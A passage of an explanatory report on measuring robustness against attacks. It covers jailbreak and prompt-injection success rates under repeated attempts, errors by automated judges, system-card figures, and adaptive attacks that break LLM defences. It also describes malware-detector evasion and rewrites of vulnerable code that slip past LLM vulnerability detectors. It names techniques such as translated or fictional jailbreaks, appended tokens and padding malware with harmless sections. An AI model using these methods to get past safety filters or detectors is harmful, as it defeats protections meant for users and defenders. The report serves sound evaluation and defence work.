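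The formula is a power law: every tenfold increase in the budget cuts the share of unbroken targets by the same factor. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*, where tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters showed the factor changing as the budget grew. If Biroli is right, the unbroken share falls faster at large budgets, and a power law fitted to small budgets underestimates the attacker's success at large ones. Hughes and colleagues saw such underestimates for the models that ended with the highest success rates. Their data aren't ideal for settling the question, though. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so the attempts weren't strictly independent.

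Most of Biroli's experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. The theory also doesn't cover attackers who refine their prompts. For now, a buyer can put some trust in a prediction for ten times the tested budget, but much less in one for a thousand times that budget.

### When the judge is wrong

An image classifier's output can be checked against a label, but a chat model's answer has to be judged harmful or not, and tests with thousands of answers use an automated judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the answers with three judges. The first searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. The second was a trained classifier. The third was a language model given written instructions to check for a refusal and rate how specific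 and convincing the answer was.

One of the attacks translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model, so it ranked first under two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which doesn't help an attacker even though it contains no refusal.

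The language model wasn't always the strictest judge. For an attack that wraps requests in science fiction, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Nobody has checked this language model's accuracy on the task, so its figures may be wrong too.

The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

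If the true attack success rate is 1%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the reported rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the reported successes are false.

Retries make this much worse, because the judge can err on every attempt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, will record success on 39.5% of targets within 50 attempts even if the attack never works. A judge that seems accurate on single answers may therefore be useless when the attacker has many attempts. In the Llama 2 test with 100 repeats, the measured success rate was 100% using the phrase search, 50% using the language model, and about 42% using an informal reading by hand.

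Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand, which removes false alarms but can leave the final attack success rate too low. Their program stopped working on a request once the judge flagged an answer. If the flag turned out to be a false alarm, the request counted as unbroken, even though the program had attempts left. They think this explains why some of their curves level off.

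Success is often easier to judge for agents, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Nasr and colleagues still verified their successful attacks by hand, in case an attack had exploited the scoring program instead of the agent.

### Figures in recent system cards

Some of the most detailed prompt-injection figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat reports the figures from the Opus 4.6 system card, the report Anthropic published with that model in February 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 5 and its rivals.

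| Model | Test | 1 attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect prompt injection (IPI) | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
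| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | IPI | – | 16.5% at 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | IPI | – | 20.0% at 15 |

The Opus 4.5 row shows why a buyer needs the whole curve of attack success rate against number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success on every target, 38% of attacks would succeed within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate gives a close estimate for 10 attempts but one that is far too high for 100.

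According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the IPI benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. The government institutes helped build the test, but the percentages come from Anthropic's own system card.

An attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts is low, but 15 is a small budget. If the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't adapt, the rate within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2%, if only a few targets are vulnerable, to 13%, if every target has the same chance of being broken on each attempt. Measuring such a low rate also requires a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly counted one in 740 failed attempts as a success, the measured rate within 15 attempts would be 2% even if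 no attack had worked.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the share of scenarios in which the same attackers could succeed with the same budget is probably below 2.3% (with 95% confidence).

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra fails to refuse each request 8.5% of the time, an attacker with ten independent attempts at each request gets 59% of them through. If the same 8.5% of requests get through every time, retrying doesn't help. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly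 through chat, but failed more often against those arriving through tools and outside content. A figure for one route is therefore a poor guide to robustness on another.

### Attackers who adapt

The type of attacker matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts in the IPI benchmark. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded against it on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The scenarios also differ, so the attacker may not account for the whole gap. The 7.03% figure also doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 is less robust in coding environments than Opus 4.6, whose figure was 0%, because only a test with the same attacker could show that.

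Nasr and colleagues give much stronger evidence. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and adapted their attacks to each one. The original evaluations of most defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two defences that let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through over 95% once the attacker adapted. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, including ones where the fixed attacks had all failed.

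This repeats what Tramèr and colleagues found for thirteen image defences in 2020. Nasr and colleagues think testing has got worse since then, because many designers of language-model defences use only a fixed list of old attacks. A defence can block the attacks on such a list without being any harder to attack in a new way.

Their results don't show how a defence performs against an attacker with limited resources. They deliberately assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails under those conditions might still stop someone who gets 15 attempts before the operator closes their account. To show this, the supplier has to run an adaptive attack limited to 15 attempts. The tests also differed between defences, so a buyer can't use the percentages to rank the defences.

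### What can still be certified

Proofs are still possible if the attacker keeps a recognisable request and only adds text to it. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The method removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter labels any of these harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

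Suppose an attacker adds 12 tokens of nonsense to the end of a harmful request, and d is 20. One of the shortened versions drops exactly those 12 tokens, leaving the original request. If the filter flags the original, the system will reject the attacked version, whatever the 12 tokens were. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. That was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

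This accuracy doesn't fall as d grows, unlike the certified accuracies for images. A larger d costs computing time instead, especially if the added text can go anywhere. For a 20-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the filter has to check:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

The fast DistilBERT filter, running on one data-centre GPU, took an average of 0.32 seconds to check a prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. A chat service couldn't make its users wait that long. Checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took only 0.3 seconds.

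Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. When checking for additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. Because most prompts are safe, the other 3% can far outnumber the harmful prompts it catches. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful, the system correctly rejects at least 92 of them and wrongly rejects about 3,000 safe ones.

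If a filter always gives the same result for the same text, as the DistilBERT filter does, the guarantee holds for any number of attempts because it covers every permitted addition. Llama 2's results vary from one run to the next, and its 92% is an average probability of detection. If every request had an 8% chance of evading detection on each attempt, an attacker could succeed on as many as 57% of requests within ten attempts.

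Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One detected over 90% of the prompts from a known attack in under 0.03 seconds each. These versions have no guarantee, so their figures are attack-tested.

The certificate covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces a word, translates the request or describes the same goal in a story, erasing tokens won't recover a request that the filter is known to flag. The 92% and 100% figures also come from blunt requests in a public test set, and an attacker can start from a request that the filter misses.

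## Measuring how malware detectors withstand functionality-preserving changes

Malware writers have almost as much freedom as people who write jailbreaks. They can change any number of bytes, provided the program still does its job, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a disk. The distance between the original and altered files is a poor guide to whether the program still works, because changing one byte can stop it from running, while adding two million can leave it working perfectly. A realistic test therefore limits the attacker to functionality-preserving transformations, which keep the behaviour the attacker needs.

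### From features back to programs

Many detectors reduce a program to a list of numbers, its feature vector, before classifying it. For Android apps, each number is often 1 or 0, depending on whether the app asks for a certain permission or contains a certain call to the operating system. Suppose a detector uses five features and catches a malicious app, but would label a slightly different vector harmless:

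| Feature | Malicious app | Vector labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to read contacts | 1 | 1 |
| Asks to send texts | 1 | 0 |
| Opens a network connection | 1 | 1 |
| Shows adverts | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the camera | 0 | 0 |

A real attacker can change two numbers in the vector only by changing the app. They can turn on "shows adverts" by adding advertising code. To turn off "asks to send texts", they have to remove the permission, but an app that makes money by texting premium-rate numbers would then stop working.

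A change to a program's feature vector may not correspond to any change that an attacker could make to the program while keeping it working. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. Images don't have this problem, because their pixels are the features. A test that edits malware vectors directly can count successes that no attacker could achieve, much as a radius around word embeddings covers points that no text produces.

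Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on realistic attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). As McFadden and colleagues summarise them, they are:

- Available transformations. The attacker can make every change in practice. Someone without the source code, for example, can't rewrite the program from scratch.
- Preserved semantics. The altered program keeps its original malicious behaviour.
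- Plausibility. The program looks realistic to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The changes survive whatever the defender does to the file before classifying it. A defender who clears unused header bytes, for instance, undoes any attack that only altered those bytes.

The transformations available in a test make up the attacker's capability set. McFadden and colleagues distinguish this set from the attacker's strategy, the method of choosing among them. A new attack may seem to have a better strategy than an old one only because it has more transformations available, so a fair comparison uses the same set for both.

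### What 91% at 128 bytes means

The best-known certificate for malware, from Huang and colleagues, covers any edits to a file's bytes, up to a fixed number, and uses none of these constraints. The underlying detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of raw bytes. Its smoothed version uses the same random deletions and majority vote as the certificates for text.

The certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes comes from Sleipnir2, a collection with 13,904 Windows test files, about half of them malicious. Huang and colleagues tried six deletion rates. The last column below is the radius that the formula for text certificates gives when all 4,000 copies of a file get the same label:

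| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Radius from a unanimous vote (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 691 |

At 99.5%, the calculation for a unanimous vote, with the 5% error probability that Huang and colleagues use, is:

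lower bound on the vote share = 0.05^(1/4,000) = 0.99925

radius = ⌊ log(1.5 − 0.99925) / log 0.995 ⌋ = 137

The median radius therefore mostly reflects the deletion rate and the number of copies. At least half of the files received a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote, which gives 137, the largest radius the formula allows (up to about six copies can dissent without lowering it). A detector that called every file malicious would have the same median. This limit also explains why the versions that count edits in bytes and in machine instructions both had a median of 137.

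The 91% is more informative, because it counts only files that were correctly labeled and had a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. At this deletion rate, that radius requires a vote share of at least about 97.4%. But the 91% covers both malicious and harmless files, and a buyer mainly needs to know about the malicious ones. Before any attack, the detector missed 6.8% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. Together with the 91%, these error rates imply that between 82% and 93% of the malicious files were both detected and certified at 128 bytes.

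The result also comes from the easier of two collections. The other, VTFeed, contains files people submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, over two weeks in 2020. On VTFeed, the ordinary detector's accuracy was 98.9%, while the smoothed detector's was 92.1% at a 97% deletion rate and 86.9% at 99%. Huang and colleagues report no results for VTFeed at higher deletion rates, and at 99% the radius can't exceed 68 bytes, so there is no evidence that the method can certify 128 bytes on this collection at any useful accuracy.

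### A larger radius for malicious files

A malware detector doesn't need equal protection in both directions, because few attackers want a harmless program flagged. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried flagging a file when fewer than half of its copies got the label "malicious". If t is the share of votes needed, the radius for a malicious file becomes

r = ⌊ log(1 + t − μ) / log p ⌋

where μ is the share of copies labelled malicious and p is the deletion rate. Setting t to one half gives the earlier formula. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the results were:

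| Votes needed to flag a file | Median radius, malicious files | Largest possible | Median radius, harmless files | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 138 | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 | 459 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 578 | 597 | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 | 918 | 1 | 7.1% |

The share of missed files barely changes because the designers adjusted the underlying detector each time to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The smaller radius for harmless files probably matters little, because those certificates can also cover edits that make a program harmful. If a supplier of a smoothed detector quotes one radius for both kinds of file, it may be giving up a fourfold improvement in the radius for malicious files.

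Even so, a radius of 578 bytes covers only the two attacks that change file headers. The next smallest attack had a median distance of 17.2 KB. With an ordinary majority vote, a radius that large would need a deletion rate of about 99.996%, which leaves roughly 40 bytes of a 1 MB file. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, which leaves about 1,000 bytes, accuracy had already fallen to 83.7%.

### Attacks far outside the radius

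Huang and colleagues attacked a different detector from the one with the 91% certificate. The attacked detector used a deletion rate of 97%, at which no certificate can exceed 22 bytes. Even the 58-byte header attack is typically outside that radius, and Disp, the attack that moves blocks of code, is typically about 800 times the radius.

Huang and colleagues attacked 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file and counted a success if any run got past the detector. The results show how often each attack succeeded without smoothing and with it:

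| Attack | Median distance | Sleipnir2, ordinary → smoothed | VTFeed, ordinary → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Disp, queries only | 17.2 KB | 0.8% → 0% | 10.9% → 0% |
| Disp, full access | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Slack, full access | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| GAMMA, queries only | 2.10 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100.0% |

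(The distances come from the Sleipnir2 files.)

Smoothing helped against Disp on both collections, although no certificate covers changes that large. Its effect on the two largest attacks varied by collection. It made Slack more successful on Sleipnir2 and less successful on VTFeed, and did the reverse for GAMMA, which appends harmless sections. Even with smoothing, an attacker who could use every attack would succeed on at least 85.3% of the Sleipnir2 files and all of the VTFeed files.

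Huang and colleagues suspect that such large additions drown out the signs of malice, much as spammers pad messages with innocent words. File sizes support this explanation. If GAMMA appends 2.1 MB to a typical Sleipnir2 file of about 250 KB, nearly nine tenths of the result comes from harmless programs. Random deletion keeps the same proportions, so most of what the detector sees in each copy is harmless.

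They also tested the smoothed detector on altered files from the attacks on the ordinary one. On Sleipnir2, Slack's success rate in this test was only 2.9%, compared with 85.3% when the attack targeted the smoothed detector directly. A supplier who tested with such files could therefore report near immunity to an attack that usually works when aimed at the supplier's own detector. GAMMA's files from the attack on the ordinary detector succeeded 99.6% of the time, so GAMMA did not need to target the smoothed detector directly.

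### A proof without a radius

Gimenez and colleagues avoid using distance. Their method uses only features that the attacker can't reduce, and a monotone detector, meaning one whose score never falls when a feature rises.

Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P → P′ if some sequence of them turns program P into program P′. Let φ(P) be the feature vector of P, f the detector's scoring function and τ the score at which it flags a program. The detector is robust if, whenever P → P′,

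f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

So if the detector flags the original program, it also flags every version that the attacker can make. The proof takes three steps:

1. The transformations in M never lower a feature, so every number in φ(P′) is at least as large as the same number in φ(P).
2. The detector is monotone, so f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)).
3. If f(φ(P)) was at least τ, then so is f(φ(P′)).

This argument doesn't depend on the number or size of the changes, so it covers an attacker who adds two megabytes as well as one who adds two bytes. It uses no sampling and has no error probability.

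Suppose a detector gives a program one point for each section (the blocks that make up a Windows program), a tenth of a point for each function it imports from other software, and five points if it has no digital signature. The detector flags any program with at least 12 points. An unsigned piece of malware with 6 sections and 30 imported functions has 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 points. If the attacker appends ten harmless sections, as GAMMA might, the score rises to 24.

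The same rule causes false alarms. For example, a signed, harmless program with 15 sections and 40 imported functions scores 19. A more flexible detector could learn that large, signed programs are usually safe, but a monotone detector must flag any program whose feature values are all at least as high as those of a program it already flags.

### The price in detection quality

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, assuming an attacker who doesn't have the malware's source code. They compared these features with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand, by running eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples and limiting each attack to 60 seconds. Robustness is the share of samples that the detector still caught after every attack. Detection quality is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing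 gives 50%.

| Detector | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: robustness | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

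(Boosted trees and random forests combine many simple decision rules. The paper's text defines robustness the wrong way round, as the share of samples that at least one attack got past the detector, but its discussion of the results makes the intended meaning clear.)

On the 40 features, the monotone detectors have a guarantee but detect malware poorly. The ordinary neural network also stopped all eight attacks tested, with an AUC more than 20 points higher than the monotone network's, but it has no guarantee against other attacks. Even for those eight, seeing no successes in 200 samples only shows that the success rate is probably below 1.5%. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which has the best detection quality but no guarantee and slightly less robustness.

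AUC also averages over all possible thresholds, while a working detector uses one. Huang and colleagues allowed 0.5% false alarms, and a buyer can't tell from an AUC of 76.2% how much malware a detector would catch at that false-alarm rate. Buyers should ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

On EMBER, the monotone detectors were less robust than their ordinary counterparts because many EMBER features can decrease when an attacker adds content to a program. One group of features records each byte value's share of the program's readable text. If a value makes up 300 of 1,000 bytes, adding 1,000 other bytes cuts its share from 30% to 15%. Its count stays at 300, so a count would meet the proof's requirement that additions never lower a feature, but a share does not.

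The proof also fails if the attacker can swap one operating-system call for another that does the same job. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, the attacker replaces a file-creation call with an equivalent version, so the count of the original call falls by one, which may lower the score. Counting both calls together solves this, but only if the designer knows about the swap. An attacker with the source code can also remove imported functions, lowering a count the designer thought was safe.

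Designers can look for safe features automatically. Gimenez and colleagues used 1,033 attacked programs as examples and kept only the EMBER features whose values had never decreased. Monotone boosted trees then had an AUC of 86.7% and stopped every attack, a much better result than with the 40 hand-picked features. But this guarantee depends on the examples, because a transformation missing from them may lower one of the remaining features.

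In principle, robustness doesn't require poor detection. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by processing its features in the right way. Finding that processing is difficult. When they tried to learn it from examples, they got an AUC of 93.0% and 96.0% robustness, but without a guarantee.

### Twenty tries with only a label

Without a proof of robustness, a detector's figure depends on the attack used to test it. In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues published one of the most extensive tests so far, on Android malware. Their attack, REPLICANT, assumes that the attacker sees only the detector's label, "malicious" or "benign". The attacker practises on a substitute detector trained on different apps, and learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add and when to submit the result.

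The test covered seven types of detector, three sets of features and two training years, which makes 42 targets. Each of the 42 corresponding substitutes attacked each target, giving 1,764 pairings. Every attack used the same collection of code pieces and had 20 tries per app:

| Attack | Success, substitute of the same type and year | Success, all pairings |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
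| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% |

REPLICANT needed an average of 7.4 tries per app across all pairings. Choosing code at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so the capability set accounts for about three quarters of REPLICANT's success. A supplier could therefore report a low success rate for any attack strategy by giving the attacker only a few harmless pieces of code.

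An older attack can also make a detector look much safer than it is. One of the seven detectors let through 25.2% of apps under APG when the substitute was of the same type. Under REPLICANT, with the same code and number of tries, it let through 90.2%.

The 78.8% average depends on the choice of test apps. It applies to malware from the year after each detector's training. The average was 70.0% for malware from the training year and 95.4% for malware from three years later. Counting an app as malware only if at least four antivirus products flagged it, instead of two, raised the 78.8% average to 94.1%.

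All these rates cover only malware that every detector caught before it was altered. McFadden and colleagues report that 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022 was misclassified, so many attackers wouldn't have needed to alter their malware to evade detection. These rates have the same problem as the attack success rates for images, so a buyer needs to see them alongside the detection rate on unaltered malware.

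The test also applied the known effect of each piece of code to the app's feature vector instead of building each altered app. This is more realistic than editing the vector freely, because every change corresponds to real code, but an app that crashed after the change would still count as a success.

### When the capability set grows

Adversarial training makes detectors much harder to attack, at least with the methods used in training. McFadden and colleagues put detectors through 15 rounds of it, adding the successful attacks to the training data each time. They then attacked the hardened detectors with white-box versions of REPLICANT and APG:

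| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT protected detectors from both attacks, but training against APG left them vulnerable to REPLICANT. The random forest trained against APG missed 7.8% of apps under APG and 77.4% under REPLICANT. A supplier who trained and tested with APG alone could truthfully report the 7.8% figure.

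Training detectors against REPLICANT modestly lowered their average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month of use, from 80.4% to 74.8%. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

In all these tests, the designers trained against the same code pieces that the attackers later used. Real attackers find new ones. To measure the effect, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against half of the pieces and then gave the attackers the other half in five stages:

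| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT, same half | Success of REPLICANT, full set |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

Doubling the capability set removed nearly all the protection. The 8.7% figure holds only for an attacker who knows only the transformations the designers trained against. A supplier should therefore state which transformations the test included and when the list was last updated, and should test with some transformations held back from training.

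Gimenez and colleagues' proof suggests using a monotone detector instead. The code pieces in this test only turn features on, so a monotone detector on the same features would resist all of them, along with any new piece that only adds features. McFadden and colleagues didn't include one in the test, so it isn't clear how much malware it would miss. The guarantee would no longer hold if an attacker found a way to turn a feature off.

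Changes to the detector also affect its measured robustness. Attackers trained before the hardening and then left unchanged got an average of 0.1% of apps past the hardened detectors over three years, far below the 9.9% for attackers trained against the hardened versions. Detection of unaltered malware fell steeply over the same period. Regular updates with new, unaltered apps reduced this loss, raising the average F1 score over the three years from 29.5% to 47.9%, but they also raised the unchanged attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. When McFadden and colleagues added freshly attacked malware to each update, that rate was only 0.6%. A robustness figure therefore applies to only one version of a detector, and the supplier has to measure it again after each update.

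### Does the altered program still work?

Attack success rates for malware are too high if they count modified programs that no longer work. To keep programs working, Huang et al. and Gimenez et al. rely on the design of published attacks, and McFadden et al. rely on the design of the code pieces. A tester can also check whether the modified programs still work.

A file-structure check reads the altered file without running it. It confirms that the headers and sections follow the format and that the original code and data are still there, byte for byte. The check is quick and gives the same result every time. If an attack only fills unused space or appends sections, an intact original is good evidence that the program still works, unless the program checks its own file for changes. If an attack moves or rewrites code, the check can show that the file is valid but not that it behaves as before.

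The other way is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tarallo* for an attack on detectors that watch a program's calls to the operating system as it runs. No method can prove in general that two programs behave identically, and the same malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, so they ran each program five times before the change and five times after. They listed the calls that appeared in every original run and accepted the altered program if each of those calls appeared in at least one of its runs.

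By this test, 89% of the altered programs kept their behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues call this a lower bound, because some of the other 11% may have failed only through random variation. But the test can also be too lenient. Suppose three original runs produce these calls:

A, B, C, D

A, B, C

A, B, C, E

The altered program has to make calls A, B and C. It passes even if it makes only A and B in one run and only A and C in another, so that neither run includes all three. Malware that recognises the sandbox and does almost nothing there can pass just as easily.

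A tester can measure the effect of random variation by running the unaltered program ten times and treating five of the runs as if they came from an altered version. If 92% of unaltered programs pass, a pass rate of 89% for altered ones suggests that the attack broke few of them. The main drawback is the running time. Digregorio and colleagues limited each run to five minutes. At that limit, ten runs each for 500 programs take up to 417 hours, or about 12 hours on their 35 virtual machines. It makes sense to run the structure check on every file and the sandbox test on a random sample of the successful attacks and on all those that moved code.

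Running the altered program also shows whether the attack still works outside the feature vector. Digregorio and colleagues first edited only the recorded list of calls, lengthening it by up to 20%, and got past the detector 97.4% of the time. They then altered real programs and ran them again. With the same 20% limit, the better of their two methods succeeded in 837 of 1,120 runs, or 74.7%, and the other in 56.9%. The real programs varied between runs, and the attack could add only calls that each program already imported. For real programs, the "up to 99%" success rate in the paper's summary comes from a subgroup in which 72 of 73 runs succeeded.

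A success should count only if the altered program gets past the detector and still works. If 11% of the altered programs used to calculate the 74.7% evasion rate were broken, the valid success rate could be anywhere from about 64% (if every broken program got past the detector) to about 75% (if none did). A supplier can remove this uncertainty by running both tests on the same programs and reporting the share that pass both.

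## Measuring how source-code vulnerability detectors withstand rewriting

A vulnerability detector reads the source code that programmers write and flags flaws that an attacker could exploit. Many detectors are now language models, and some software projects automatically run a detector on every contribution and block whatever it flags. Someone who wants to get vulnerable code past this check can rewrite it in any way that leaves the flaw in place. Many such rewrites are possible because the compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, ignores much of the text that the detector reads.

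Take this function in C, which copies a piece of text into a space for 16 characters:

```
void save(char *input) {
    char name[16];
    if (strlen(input) <= 16)
        strcpy(name, input);
}
```

Suppose a C program checks that an input's length is `<= 16` before copying it into a 16-character buffer. C adds a marker to the end of every string, so a 16-character input needs 17 places and overruns the buffer by one. Deleting the equals sign fixes the flaw. A radius of one character therefore includes a version with a different correct label, while adding a ten-line comment takes hundreds of edits and leaves the flaw in place. As with malware, a test has to specify which transformations the attacker can make, rather than how many characters they can change.

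### Designing the test

Most published tests draw on five families of rewrites:

| Family | Example | Why the program behaves the same |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | "name" becomes "title" throughout | The computer doesn't use the names of variables |
| Comments | A note above the function | The compiler removes it |
| Inactive preprocessor blocks | Lines that apply only in a debugging version | The compiler removes them from the normal version |
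| Unreachable code | A block that runs only if 0 is true | It never runs |
| Restructured control flow | A "while" loop becomes a "for" loop | Both loops do the same steps |

The tester must also decide how many rewrites the attacker may combine. If each of the five families is used once or left out, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to alter a function. If the comment can go in any of three places, there are 63. A supplier should state these limits and count a function as resistant only if the detector still flags every version within them.

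Each rewritten version needs a validity check. A parser catches syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but not undefined names, most of which are caught by compiling the code. Running the project's own tests shows whether the program still does its normal job, and running an input that exploits the flaw shows whether the flaw is still there. This last step matters because a rewrite may accidentally fix the flaw, in which case a detector that labels the code safe is correct.

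Few studies go as far as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who in *Beyond True or False* compiled 100 rewritten programs and had two people check that each still meant the same as the original. Five failed at first and had to be revised, although the programs were short and Lu and colleagues had protected the lines containing the flaw.

### 5,000 functions and five attacks

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six language models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public collections. Their five attacks were renaming, a comment, an unused preprocessor definition, a disabled preprocessor block and unreachable code. They made each change at one fixed place, didn't combine attacks, and did not test restructured control flow.

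An attack succeeded only if the model had flagged the original function and then clearly labelled the altered one "benign". A refusal or a garbled answer counted as resistance. From these results they calculated what they call Complete Resistance:

**Complete Resistance** = count[ functions flagged before any attack and after every attack ] / count[ functions flagged before any attack ]

This is 100% minus the union success rate. Multiplying it by the model's clean recall, the share of unaltered vulnerable functions that it flags, gives the share of all vulnerable functions that the model still catches:

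**Recall under attack** = clean recall × Complete Resistance

For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025 and the newest in the test, this is 0.7362 × 0.5596 = 41.2%. The last column below comes from a separate test on 500 safe functions:

| Model | Clean recall | Complete Resistance | Recall under attack | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 55.96% | 41.2% | 54.4% |
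| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 12.28% | 12.2% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 13.00% | 6.0% | 36.2% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 5.00% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 0.62% | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.04% | 0.32% | 0.1% | 16.8% |

StarCoder2-15B has by far the highest recall on clean code, but GPT-5-mini catches more than three times as many vulnerable functions under attack.

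These figures are for attacks developed against a different model and reused unchanged. For three of the models, Sun and colleagues also developed attacks against the model itself. Those attacks reduced Complete Resistance from 12.28% to 9.61% for StarCoder2-15B, from 0.32% to 0.13% for Llama3.1-8B, and from 5.00% to 0.12% for CodeAstra. CodeAstra still flagged only 4 of the 3,454 functions it had originally detected.

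### False alarms come first

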